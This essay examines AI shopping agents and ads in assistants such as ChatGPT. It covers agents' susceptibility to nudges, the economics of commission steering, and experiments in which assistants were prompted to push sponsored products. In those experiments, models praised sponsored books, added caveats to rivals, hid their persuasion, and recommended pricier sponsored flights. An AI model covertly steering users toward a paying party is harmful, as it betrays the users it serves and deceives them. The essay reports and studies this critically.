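Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested how models respond to such designs in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*. They added nudges to a game in which players choose among baskets containing hidden prizes. Players can spend points to uncover part of a basket's contents, and should stop when more information is no longer worth the points. The figures below come from *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), which covers the 14 models tested, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5.

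| Nudge | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| One basket is preselected | 88% took it | Several took it 99–100% of the time |
| The game suggests a random basket at the start | 35% took it | Many took it much more often |
| The game suggests a basket late on | 25% took it | Some took it only 7–13% of the time |
| The game highlights less useful information | 57% used it | Most used it 83–100% of the time |

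The gap between models and people is smallest for defaults, because people accepted them so often that the models could hardly do so more. The gap is more worrying for highlighting, where the models spent points on information that mattered less. Models that reason at length before acting behaved more like people in some set-ups, but Dolan reports that such reasoning could make an agent 30 to 100 times as expensive to run.

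Accepting a default doesn't always lead to a worse choice. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) describes an earlier round by the same researchers, with eight older models, in which the preselected basket was usually a good one. With it, GPT-4o Mini's average score rose from 143 points to 180, while people's rose from 161 to 175. The model did better by accepting the default than by searching for itself. How well such an agent does therefore depends on whether the page is honest, and the traveler who sent it never sees the page.

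A grid of baskets is also very different from a real store. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in a mock online shop, where each had to put one of two similar products in the cart. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| Feature | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
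| Higher customer rating | 5 | 62 | 47 |
| Lower price | 9 | 25 | 33 |
| A promotional line, such as "This product is a best seller!" | 10 | 13 | 37 |

When the two products had the same rating and price, the promotional line added 53 points for GPT-5 and 56 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 therefore used the line mainly as a tie-breaker. The most effective line called the product the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site.

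These figures may overstate how gullible the agents are. The human group had only 30 people, who were never asked to choose between products with equal ratings and prices. Of the features in the table, only the promotional line had a statistically reliable effect on them. They may also have made their fifty hypothetical purchases without much care. An agent with no information about its user has good reason to buy the better-rated product. But the researchers point out that customer ratings often track objective quality poorly, and the agents treated small differences in ratings as nearly decisive.

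Telling the agent what the user wants changes its choices greatly. When the researchers wrote that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the promotional lines lost almost all their effect. When they wrote that she was on a tight budget, price dominated and ratings hardly counted. But a person who mentions her budget in passing usually means that price is one concern among several, so the traveler might get a cheap room on a loud street because she mentioned hers to be helpful.

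### Position and badges

A product's position on the page can matter as much as its price. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a mock store with eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and badges. All three models the researchers tested in detail favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the left edge, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to buy it.

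To compare such effects, the researchers converted them into prices. Their statistical model gives each feature a weight in the agent's choice, and the price increase that would exactly cancel a feature is

price increase = e^(weight of the feature ÷ weight of price) − 1

An "Overall Pick" badge offset a price increase of 92% for Claude Sonnet 4, 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude, the badge had a weight of 1.060 and price a weight of 1.623, which gives a ratio of 0.653, and e^0.653 is 1.92. If the same weights held for hotels, Claude would be equally likely to choose a $100 room and an otherwise identical $192 room with the badge. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered a product's chances of being chosen.

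Later findings are less uniform. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that a better position was worth at most 3.2% of the price for price-sensitive models, 14% for GPT-4o Mini, and more than 80% for two models whose choices depended little on price. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested newer models on a related task, choosing between two software tools. With neutral descriptions, GPT-5.4-mini chose the first tool about 97% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second about 80% of the time. Adding sales talk to a tool's description made all of these models more likely to choose it, and also adding fabricated statistics and endorsements made little further difference.

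An agent's strong preference for the first position matters to sellers even when it doesn't harm the user, as with the five equally suitable Lisbon hotels. The user is worse off when the agent overlooks a real difference. In one of Allouah and colleagues' tests, where one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper product about 9% of the time. Larger discounts reduced such errors.

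Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped. Model updates can also change, without warning, which positions the agents favor. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, and sales in the mock store shifted accordingly.

### Listings written for machines

Sellers have a reason to adapt to AI buying agents. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to an agent, without inventing features. The rewrite had no measurable effect in three quarters of cases, but some gains were large. One mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 22 percentage points.

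In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago looked for signs of this on Etsy, an online marketplace for mostly handmade goods. They define a mecha-nudge as a subtle change in how choices are presented that influences AI agents without making things materially worse for people. They examined more than six million listings from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and measured, in bits, how much a listing's text helps a language model predict which items an agent would select. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

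This usable information rose by 0.143 bits after the release, more than 40% of the largest increase possible. According to Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*, it rose, dipped, and rose again when ChatGPT became able to search live listings in 2024. It barely changed for art and collectibles, whose buyers may dislike any hint of AI. The information usable by people fell slightly, possibly by chance.

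The timing fits sellers adapting their listings to AI buyers, but also sellers using ChatGPT to write them, which could make the text easier for a language model to process. Chicago Booth acknowledges that motives varied and that some sellers were imitating successful shops. The study measures changes in the listings and doesn't show that these changed what agents bought.

### Wider search and missed options

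An agent can read 300 hotel listings in the time a person needs for one, and a simple calculation shows what that is worth. Score every hotel in Lisbon by how well it suits the traveler, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. If she looks at k hotels picked at random and takes the best of them, its expected score is about

100 × k ÷ (k + 1)

If she spends an evening comparing ten hotels herself, she finds one that scores 91. An assistant that reads all 300 listings and has perfect information about her tastes finds one that scores 99.7. Suppose the assistant considers only the 20 most famous hotels, and fame is unrelated to how well a hotel suits her. If it picks the best of those 20 for her, she gets a 95, which is better than her own choice, without spending the evening on it. But if it lists three famous hotels without regard to her tastes, the best of them scores only 75 on average.

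On these assumptions, a narrow list does the traveler little harm if the assistant has her preferences right, but a lot if it matches her poorly. The other 280 hotels lose her business either way. Even if every traveler is satisfied, most hotels may never appear on anyone's list. If no agent books a new hotel, it can't collect the reviews that would lead agents to book it.

People could make up for a narrow list by also searching on their own, but they seem to be doing less of that. PPC Land reports a study by Shi, Zhu and Gu, *Answering Without Referring* (2026), which followed the desktop browsing of more than 45,000 American households as OpenAI extended ChatGPT's search feature to more users. Access to the feature reduced queries on traditional search engines by 9.4% on average, and by 17% after twenty weeks. Some of those queries were surely simple lookups, where little was lost, but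 others would have returned a page of hotels, including some the assistant didn't mention.

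## How AI companies earn money and what each source of revenue rewards

A traveler who no longer searches for hotels herself relies on the company behind her assistant to list suitable ones. The company's incentive to do so depends on who pays it and for what. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, and usage-based fees from developers. An AI company can also collect commissions on sales, or give its assistant away to strengthen another product that makes money.

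### What each source rewards

Advertisers can pay each time an ad appears, each time someone clicks on it, or each time someone buys. When they pay per view, every extra question is valuable to the AI company because it creates another place for an ad, whereas under the other two methods the company earns money only if the user acts. ChatGPT's ads have moved toward payment for clicks and other actions. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reported that OpenAI had promised to let advertisers bid for actions, and OpenAI says that by the end of August most campaigns used bids for clicks or outcomes.

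Advertising also makes some topics worth more than others. Advertisers bid on conversations about hotels but rarely on ones about poems. Ads are unevenly spread even among shopping topics. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports a count of ads in Google's AI answers across five product categories, in which apparel and electronics dominated.

A commission is a share of a sale, so it rewards purchases, especially expensive ones. At a 5% commission, the company earns $10 if a traveler books a $200 room and $6 if she books a $120 room. It earns nothing if the assistant advises her to stay with her cousin. To collect commissions, a company has to connect the sale with the conversation, which is easiest if the purchase happens inside the assistant. OpenAI introduced shopping in ChatGPT in September 2025, with merchants including Etsy and Walmart,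 according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Perplexity, an AI search company, also lets Americans buy products in its app. It says that advertisers can't pay to have their products appear there, as Qiu and Mei (2026) note in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*.

Subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use the assistant. The company depends on renewals, so it has a reason to make the assistant useful enough to keep paying for. But it profits most from subscribers who keep paying and rarely use it.

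Developers who build a model into their own software usually pay by the amount of text it reads and writes. The AI company therefore earns more when answers are long or when a program calls the model more often than it needs to. But these customers see an itemized bill and can switch to a cheaper model, so they have more reason to notice waste than someone who pays nothing.

An assistant that comes with another product may not need to earn money itself. Microsoft gains if Copilot keeps an office paying for Word and Excel, and Google gains if Gemini keeps people on Android phones and in its search engine. This rewards the company for keeping people on its other products. According to Qiu and Mei, Meta says it may also use people's interactions with its AI to personalize ads across its platforms. A traveler who asks Meta AI about Lisbon may see no ad in the reply but see hotel ads on Instagram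 that evening.

### Light users and heavy users

Whether a customer is profitable can depend on how the company earns its money. Suppose, with invented figures, that each answer costs a company 1 cent to produce. One version of its assistant charges $20 a month and shows no ads. The other is free and earns an average of 2 cents in advertising per question.

| | Asks 300 questions a month | Asks 3,000 questions a month |
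|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $17 profit | $10 loss |
| Advertising | $3 profit | $30 profit |

The company loses money on any subscriber who asks more than 2,000 questions. It may respond with usage limits, a model that is cheaper to run or a more expensive plan for heavy users. Advertising profit rises with every question, so a company that sells ads has a reason to encourage more.

A subscription company still wants its customers to use the assistant enough to keep paying for it. If someone who asks 100 questions a month has a 20% chance of canceling each month, she stays for five months on average and, at a profit of $19 a month, brings in $95. If someone who asks 500 questions a month has a 5% chance of canceling, she stays for twenty months on average and, at $15 a month, brings in $300.

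Heavy use of the free version is profitable only if an ad brings in more than the answer costs, and 2 cents is a generous estimate of what an ad brings in. Before the holiday season, ChatGPT's ads were earning about $2 billion a year. That is roughly a fifth of a cent per message at the mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion messages a day, and traffic has probably grown since. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, asks whether ads can cover the cost of a free user. If they can't yet, the company has to limit free use, raise its income per message or accept losses while it waits for ad prices to rise.

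### How far a paid adviser can steer

A company that takes commissions on what it recommends is a paid adviser, and it can't recommend just anything. The traveler will accept a hotel as long as

loss she perceives < cost of searching herself − cost of using the assistant

The loss is the difference in dollars between what the best hotel is worth to her and what the recommended one is worth. The right-hand side is the steering bound, the largest perceived loss she will accept. A more convenient assistant takes less of her time, which raises the bound.

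Suppose her time is worth $36 an hour and she would find the best hotel on her own in three hours, at a cost of $108. Four hotels have rooms:

| Hotel | Worth to her after paying the bill | Her loss compared with A | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $340 | $60 | $20 |
| C | $300 | $100 | $40 |
| D | $260 | $140 | $60 |

A clumsy assistant takes an hour of her time, mostly because she has to keep correcting it. That hour is worth $36 to her, so the bound is $72 and the company can recommend B. A better assistant takes five minutes, worth $3, so the bound rises to $105 and the company can recommend C. The next table shows what she has left after subtracting the value of her time.

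| How she chooses | Hotel | What she has left |
|---|---|---|
| She searches by herself | A | $292 |
| She uses the slow assistant, which takes commissions | B | $304 |
| She uses the fast assistant, which takes commissions | C | $297 |
| She uses a fast assistant that takes no commissions | A | $397 |

The fast assistant saves her 55 minutes compared with the slow one but leaves her $7 worse off, because the company uses the extra convenience to sell her a worse hotel. She is still $5 better off than if she had searched alone, so she has good reason to keep using it.

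The bound limits only the losses she can perceive. Suppose hotel D is above a nightclub and is $140 worse than the best hotel, but from the description she would guess that it is only $90 worse. She accepts it because $90 is below $105, and has $257 left, which is $35 less than she would have had without an assistant.

Economists developed the parts of this argument by studying salespeople, shopping malls and financial advisers. In *Paying for Prominence* (2011), Armstrong and Zhou analyze a salesman who influences which product customers consider first. When sellers pay him commission, he promotes the product with the highest commission, and customers who know little about the market end up buying the more expensive product.

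In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (2011), Hagiu and Jullien explain why a go-between might deliberately make it harder for shoppers to find what they want. A mall that puts a popular store at the far end makes people walk past the others. The mall earns more from each visit, but some people stop coming, so its owner has to balance the two effects. In the hotel example, the company has to weigh a larger commission against the chance that the traveler goes back to searching alone. A company doesn't know each user's bound, so it would lose some users if it pushed close to it.

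### Reputation, competition and disclosure

In Inderst and Ottaviani's *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), the adviser also cares somewhat whether the product suits the customer, because bad advice can cost him later. Suppose every dollar the traveler loses costs the company 20 cents in future business. Recommending C then earns the company $40 − $20 = $20, so it profits from steering. If the figure is 50 cents, C brings in $40 but costs $50 in future business, and B brings in $20 but costs $30, so the company does best by recommending A.

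Reputation works poorly if the traveler never learns that A was better. Together, travelers might notice a pattern that one alone would miss, but that is harder if each gets a different recommendation.

Competition can lower the steering bound itself. If a rival gives honest advice just as quickly, the traveler can get it in five minutes, and the bound falls from $105 to almost nothing. But she has to know about the rival and expect better advice from it, and many people never try an alternative to their default. Competition also won't limit steering much if both assistants take commissions from the same hotels.

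Disclosure can help a customer notice more of the loss. If the traveler knows that hotel C pays $40 for her booking, she may read the reviews more carefully. In another paper, *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), Inderst and Ottaviani distinguish customers who are wary of an adviser's motives from those who believe the advice is unbiased. Compulsory disclosure protects the trusting customers, whom sellers can otherwise exploit through high prices and high commissions. Commissions can even help wary customers by giving the adviser a financial reason to learn which product suits them.

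Disclosure can also have drawbacks. In the commissions model, a seller with lower costs can afford to pay the adviser more, so commissions sometimes push customers towards the more efficient seller. Disclosure may weaken that push along with the harmful ones. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats an ad as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it comes from an independent source.

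These models describe advisers who can be paid to recommend a product. The companies that run the main assistants sell advertising space next to the answer, and say that the recommendations themselves can't be bought.

### How ads came to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its plan on January 16, 2026. According to Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, ads would appear at the bottom of answers for Americans who used the free version or Go, a plan that costs $8 a month. The $20 Plus and $200 Pro plans would have none. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would never sell users' conversations to advertisers. "We prioritise user trust and user experience over revenue", the company wrote, as quoted in The Digital Voice's *Ads are coming to ChatGPT. Do brands want in?*

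OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with logged-in adults on February 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system matches ads with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads. Somebody looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Each ad is labeled as sponsored and is separate from the answer. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on their ads but don't see the conversations. During the test, OpenAI showed no ads to users it believed were under 18 or near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics.

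ChatGPT users can switch off personalization, dismiss an ad or ask why they are seeing it. Those on the free plan can also refuse ads altogether, but they then get fewer free messages a day. This makes sense for the company, since a free user who sees no ads brings in no revenue and every answer still costs money. But it means that the people who use ChatGPT most give up the most to avoid ads.

In March, OpenAI said that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them, though it gave no figures. In May, it opened Ads Manager, a tool that lets small businesses buy ads themselves. By the end of August, it had tens of thousands of advertisers and had expanded ad sales to more than 40 countries.

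Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI had begun to allow some health and finance ads and had revised its ad rules four times since March. On September 11, Hale (2026) reported in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* that OpenAI was opening ChatGPT's ads to businesses that advertise through Amazon.

Five days later the company began testing Sponsored Agents with selected advertisers in the United States. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes them as one of several AI-powered ad formats. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser, explain what she wants, ask questions and follow a link to the seller's website. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that this conversation is labelled and separate from her original one.

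A Sponsored Agent is like a shop salesperson, whom most customers expect to favor the shop. But it appears in the same app as an assistant that users may regard as neutral, and it could use its questions to steer them, as in Banchio and colleagues' model.

People outside OpenAI can't easily tell who sees which ads on ChatGPT, because it chooses them separately for each conversation. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) presents a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Audits like this can show whether ads reach some groups more than others, which a user can't tell from her own screen. They don't by themselves show whether the answers above the ads have changed.

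### How much the ads earn

During the pilot, ChatGPT ads brought in revenue at an annual rate of a little over $100 million, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT*. By the end of August the rate was $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in early December that the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday. These figures project revenue from a short period over a full year, so a busy shopping week inflates them.

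OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion between July and September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At $2 billion a year, ads bring in $500 million a quarter, about a twentieth of that revenue. Most of the company's money still comes from customers who pay it directly.

Not all advertisers get good value yet. Rijo reports that a visit from a ChatGPT ad earned shops $0.89, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. A shop would need to pay about $0.26 for a ChatGPT click to get the same return as on Google, but the one advertising account whose price Rijo could cite had paid $1.72. At that price, each dollar spent on ads would bring in about 52 cents in sales. OpenAI cites an online shop that did better, making three dollars in sales for every dollar it spent. We can't infer much about the average advertiser from either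 example.

If prices are that far above what clicks are worth, OpenAI will have to lower them or make each click more valuable. It could make clicks more valuable by matching ads better, which might also help users. It could also make ads more prominent or more persuasive, but that would make its promises harder to keep.

### How the auction works

When several advertisers want the same ad slot, an auction determines whose ad appears. Qiu and Mei describe ChatGPT's ad auction as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction in which relevance to the conversation matters most. The system assesses relevance from the ad's text, the page it links to and the advertiser's hints about suitable contexts. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation and runs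 the auction.

The following example is illustrative. It uses a standard formula from search advertising, and OpenAI's may differ:

score = bid per click × relevance

The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up:

price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

The traveler has asked for a quiet hotel near the river in Lisbon, and three companies bid.

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Score |
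|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain | $2.00 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| Booking site | $3.00 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Luggage maker | $4.00 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

The hotel chain wins although it made the lowest bid, and it pays 1.50 ÷ 0.9 = $1.67 per click. Because the price depends on the runner-up, the chain can't pay less by lowering its bid slightly, so it does best to bid what a click is worth to it. The weighting also protects users from ads unrelated to their question, because the luggage maker would have to bid more than $9 to win.

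A noisy hotel by the river could be highly relevant to this conversation but unsuitable for the user, and nothing in the auction would exclude it. The result also depends heavily on the relevance values, which outsiders can't check. If the system put the booking site's relevance at 0.7, the site's score would rise to 2.10. It would win and pay 1.80 ÷ 0.7 = $2.57, which is 90 cents more per click for OpenAI.

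### What other companies do

Qiu and Mei compiled the companies' official positions as of May 2026.

| Company | Position on ads |
|---|---|
| Google | Shows ads above, below and in some markets within the AI summaries on its search pages |
| Microsoft | Shows ads below Copilot's answers, chosen from the whole conversation, with a line that explains the connection |
| Meta | May use conversations with Meta AI to personalize ads elsewhere; has not disclosed paid placement in the chat itself |
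| Anthropic | Promises no ads beside conversations with Claude, no advertiser influence on answers and no unsolicited product placement |

Google has carried ads over from search into its AI summaries. But two days before OpenAI's announcement in January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app. It can wait to put ads in its chatbot because it already makes about $265 billion a year from advertising, much of it from search, while OpenAI has no other very large source of income.

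Anthropic's promise not to show ads removes a direct reason to steer users towards advertisers. It also suits a company that sells mainly to businesses and subscribers, who would probably object to ads in a product they pay for. But usage fees still reward long answers and heavy use. The promise is also Anthropic's own policy, which the company could change as its finances change, just as OpenAI changed its plans.

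### Whether ads widen access

OpenAI argues that advertising covers the cost of serving people who can't or won't pay. Running ChatGPT for more than a billion people a week is expensive, and ads let the company offer more of it free or at a low price. The argument has merit, since a tenant who needs help with an eviction notice may not have $20 a month to spare, and an ad for a moving company does her little harm if the explanation above it is sound. In India, where ChatGPT Go costs about $4.40 a month, an ad-supported plan could reach many people who can't afford American prices.

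Many users seem willing to accept ads in exchange for free access. In the experiments in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), free users preferred a version with ads, while people who already paid preferred to keep paying. Participants were imagining a ChatGPT with ads, so the experiments measured stated preferences. People were less accepting of ads within the answers themselves. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 64.6% called such ads unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable.

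So far, though, ads pay for only a small part of that access. Ad revenue of $2 billion a year comes to less than $2 for each of the about 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay, while a Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. The figure per free user is higher in countries where OpenAI shows ads. Paying customers and investors must still be covering most of the cost of free use. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to internal documents cited by EMARKETER.

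### Whether the separation will last

Critics worry that the company will gradually blend ads into answers because it has so much to gain from doing so. Users can easily ignore an ad below an answer, but a recommendation in the answer carries the assistant's authority. Qiu and Mei describe current AI ads as "defined by restraint" and note that researchers have already designed systems that go much further, including auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the wording of an answer as the model writes it.

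Technical difficulty won't necessarily stop companies from putting ads in assistants' answers. Xu and colleagues propose a fairly cautious system in which the assistant writes its answer first and an auction then places labeled, prewritten ads between the paragraphs. Advertisers bid on broad topics such as hotels or airlines and never see the conversation. Each winner pays for the value that other advertisers lose because its ad is shown. With 100,000 simulated advertisers and 100 possible ad positions, a laptop computed the auction's result in about 1.25 seconds.

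OpenAI's record gives some support to both sides. Ads remain labeled and outside the answer, and Sponsored Agents run in separate conversations. Digiday found that the company's ad executives repeatedly said user experience comes before advertisers' returns. But within months OpenAI has widened the range of ads it permits, and it says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. These changes don't break its promise about answers, but they suggest that the rules surrounding that promise can change quickly.

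The company also has a strong reason to keep its word. People follow an assistant's advice partly because they believe it serves their interests, and a scandal could drive away subscribers, who bring in far more money than advertisers do. This incentive will weaken as advertising supplies a larger share of revenue. Concern for reputation also protects users only against changes that somebody can detect.

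Qiu and Mei rank commercial influence by how hard it is to see. Naming a particular hotel is the most visible kind. An assistant could instead describe hotels in general more warmly than rented apartments, guide the traveler towards a booking page, or gradually change what she wants from a holiday. They measure influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = chance of recommending a product with the commercial intervention − chance of recommending it without

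Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel chain in 25% of relevant conversations, and in 30% after the chain becomes a large advertiser. If nothing else has changed, the advertiser's influence adds five recommendations per 100 conversations. Each answer looks ordinary on its own, so an auditor could detect the change only by comparing many answers, and would still need to know what the assistant would have recommended without the advertiser. The company can test this by switching off whatever favors the advertiser, but outsiders have to infer it.

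## How far paid recommendations change what people choose

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the effect of paid promotion on people's choices by running their own shop, where they could switch an advertiser's influence on and off.

### A book with a hidden sponsor

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each person browsed a catalog of 5,495 real titles, priced at $7.40 on average, and picked one to receive after the study. Logistical problems later led the researchers to pay participants the price of the book instead, but nobody knew that at the time. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were as good as the others on average, and a person unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

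Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five models. Three were American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

| Group | How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Put them at the top of each results page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
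| Chat placement | Showed them first in the chat, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | Also told the assistant to talk people into them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a label | Also warned people and marked the books "Sponsored" | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | Told the assistant to persuade people without letting it show | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

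Replacing the search page with a chat made no clear difference to what people chose. The gap of 4.4 percentage points could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a gap of up to about 10. Telling the assistant to persuade people added another 34 points, and the researchers found no reliable differences among the five models.

Placement may matter more outside the experiment, because people who have signed up to choose a book may look through more of the list than someone booking a hotel on a lunch break. In Allcott and colleagues' search study, the order of results had a large effect on clicks.

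Only 22.3% of the persuasion group reported any bias, and only 14.6% did in the group whose assistant concealed it. Those who did usually identified the favored books correctly (80.1% and 68.0% accuracy, respectively), so the main problem was that most people didn't suspect bias.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or exchange it for $1. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistants actually persuaded people, since those who had merely given in should have been more likely to take the dollar. But most participants preferred $1 to a book that cost about $7, which suggests that they didn't care much which one they had picked. An assistant can probably change a choice like that more easily than the choice of a mortgage. People who followed the assistant also had little to regret,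 because the sponsored books were as good as the rest.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group (possibly by chance), 3.2 points in the chat placement group, and about 5 points in each persuasion group. A 5-point fall means roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book changed their minds.

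### How the assistants persuaded people

The assistants in the persuasion group praised sponsored books with superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often than other books. They also tied sponsored books to the person's tastes 65 points more often and mentioned the books' popularity 33 points more often. They rarely made outright false claims, and the rate differed by 3 points between sponsored and other books.

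How the assistants treated the other books seems to have mattered more. They added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often, and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. These two tactics were the best predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book. The models picked their own tactics in each conversation, so the link may not be causal. Few conversations lacked praise, so its effect was also hard to measure.

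An assistant could sell the Lisbon traveler a hotel in the same way. It might spend four sentences on the paying hotel's terrace, then mention that a rival "may not suit light sleepers". All of this could be true, and she would have no reason to think a payment had influenced the remark about light sleepers.

When told to hide their intent, the models personalized less, and the gap between sponsored and unsponsored books in how often they were described flatly shrank from 42 points to 8. The models still wrote on average 29 more words about sponsored books than unsponsored ones (down from 67) and added caveats to unsponsored books 38 points more often. Even with the instruction to hide their intent, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was about 14 points higher than with chat placement.

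### Where today's ads fit

ChatGPT's ads resemble the placement groups more than the persuasion groups. Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa ran 91 simulated accounts through more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the ads were clearly separate from the text of the replies and usually promoted a company rather than a particular product.

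An ad below an answer is more separate from the assistant's suggestions than the sponsored books were in the chat placement group, where the assistant listed them, unlabeled, among its own suggestions. Based on Salvi and colleagues' evidence, such an ad probably changes few choices compared with an assistant that argues for a product, but even a small effect can be worth a lot of money across a billion users.

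Ads may also reach some users more than others. In the audit, accounts set up to look like lower-income users were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 in household income, which compounds to a drop of about a third over $20,000. The audit can't show whether advertisers' targeting, the accounts' conversations or something else caused this.

A company could make its assistant behave much more like the ones in the persuasion groups without changing how its ads look. Salvi and colleagues only added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing directions a model receives before the user types anything. Training a model to increase sales could have a similar effect even without that instruction, if the model learned that lukewarm descriptions of rival products led to more purchases. OpenAI (2026) promises that ChatGPT's answers remain "independent and unbiased",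 which rules out both methods.

Ads that people can talk to are another way to influence choices. Adthena's *ChatGPT ads are live* (2026), a guide for advertisers, notes that users can ask ChatGPT about the product in an ad. An even-handed reply helps them judge the ad. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* described plans for more conversational formats, and OpenAI's Sponsored Agents now let users talk with an agent that an advertiser pays for.

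The experiment's nearest equivalent to a Sponsored Agent is persuasion with a label, where 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book. But a person who opens a Sponsored Agent has already clicked on an ad, so she may be more interested in the product or more wary. The agent also has less control over how she sees the alternatives. If ChatGPT has just given her a fair account of three hotels, one hotel's agent can criticize the other two, but it can't remove what she has already read.

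### Ads inside the answer

Ads written into an assistant's reply have no separate box or conversation to mark them off. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) prompted chatbots to work personalized ads into their replies. This lowered the models' scores on some standard tests by only about 2%, so an assistant can carry ads and remain nearly as capable. People often failed to recognize the ads, even when the reply included a disclosure.

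Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, examined where people prefer ads to appear in an AI assistant's answers. They added the same short ad to each answer in 258 conversations, placing it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared the versions in pairs, with and without a "Sponsored" label, and gave 18,576 judgments in all. They tended to dislike the positions that made an ad most visible. Labeling the ad shifted their preference towards the end of the answer.

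A labeling rule could therefore affect where ads go as well as what people know about them. Marked ads bother people more in the middle of an answer, so a company that has to mark its ads has more reason to place them elsewhere. However, the participants weren't buying anything. They judged text on a screen and reported which ad they would be more likely to click if they had to click one.

### Whether models follow a seller's instructions

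The persuasion groups depended on models following the shop's instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on a milder instruction. Each model played an assistant on a flight-booking site, with a system prompt that encouraged but didn't require it to favor certain airlines. It had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price.

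Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the newer ones, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended it to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

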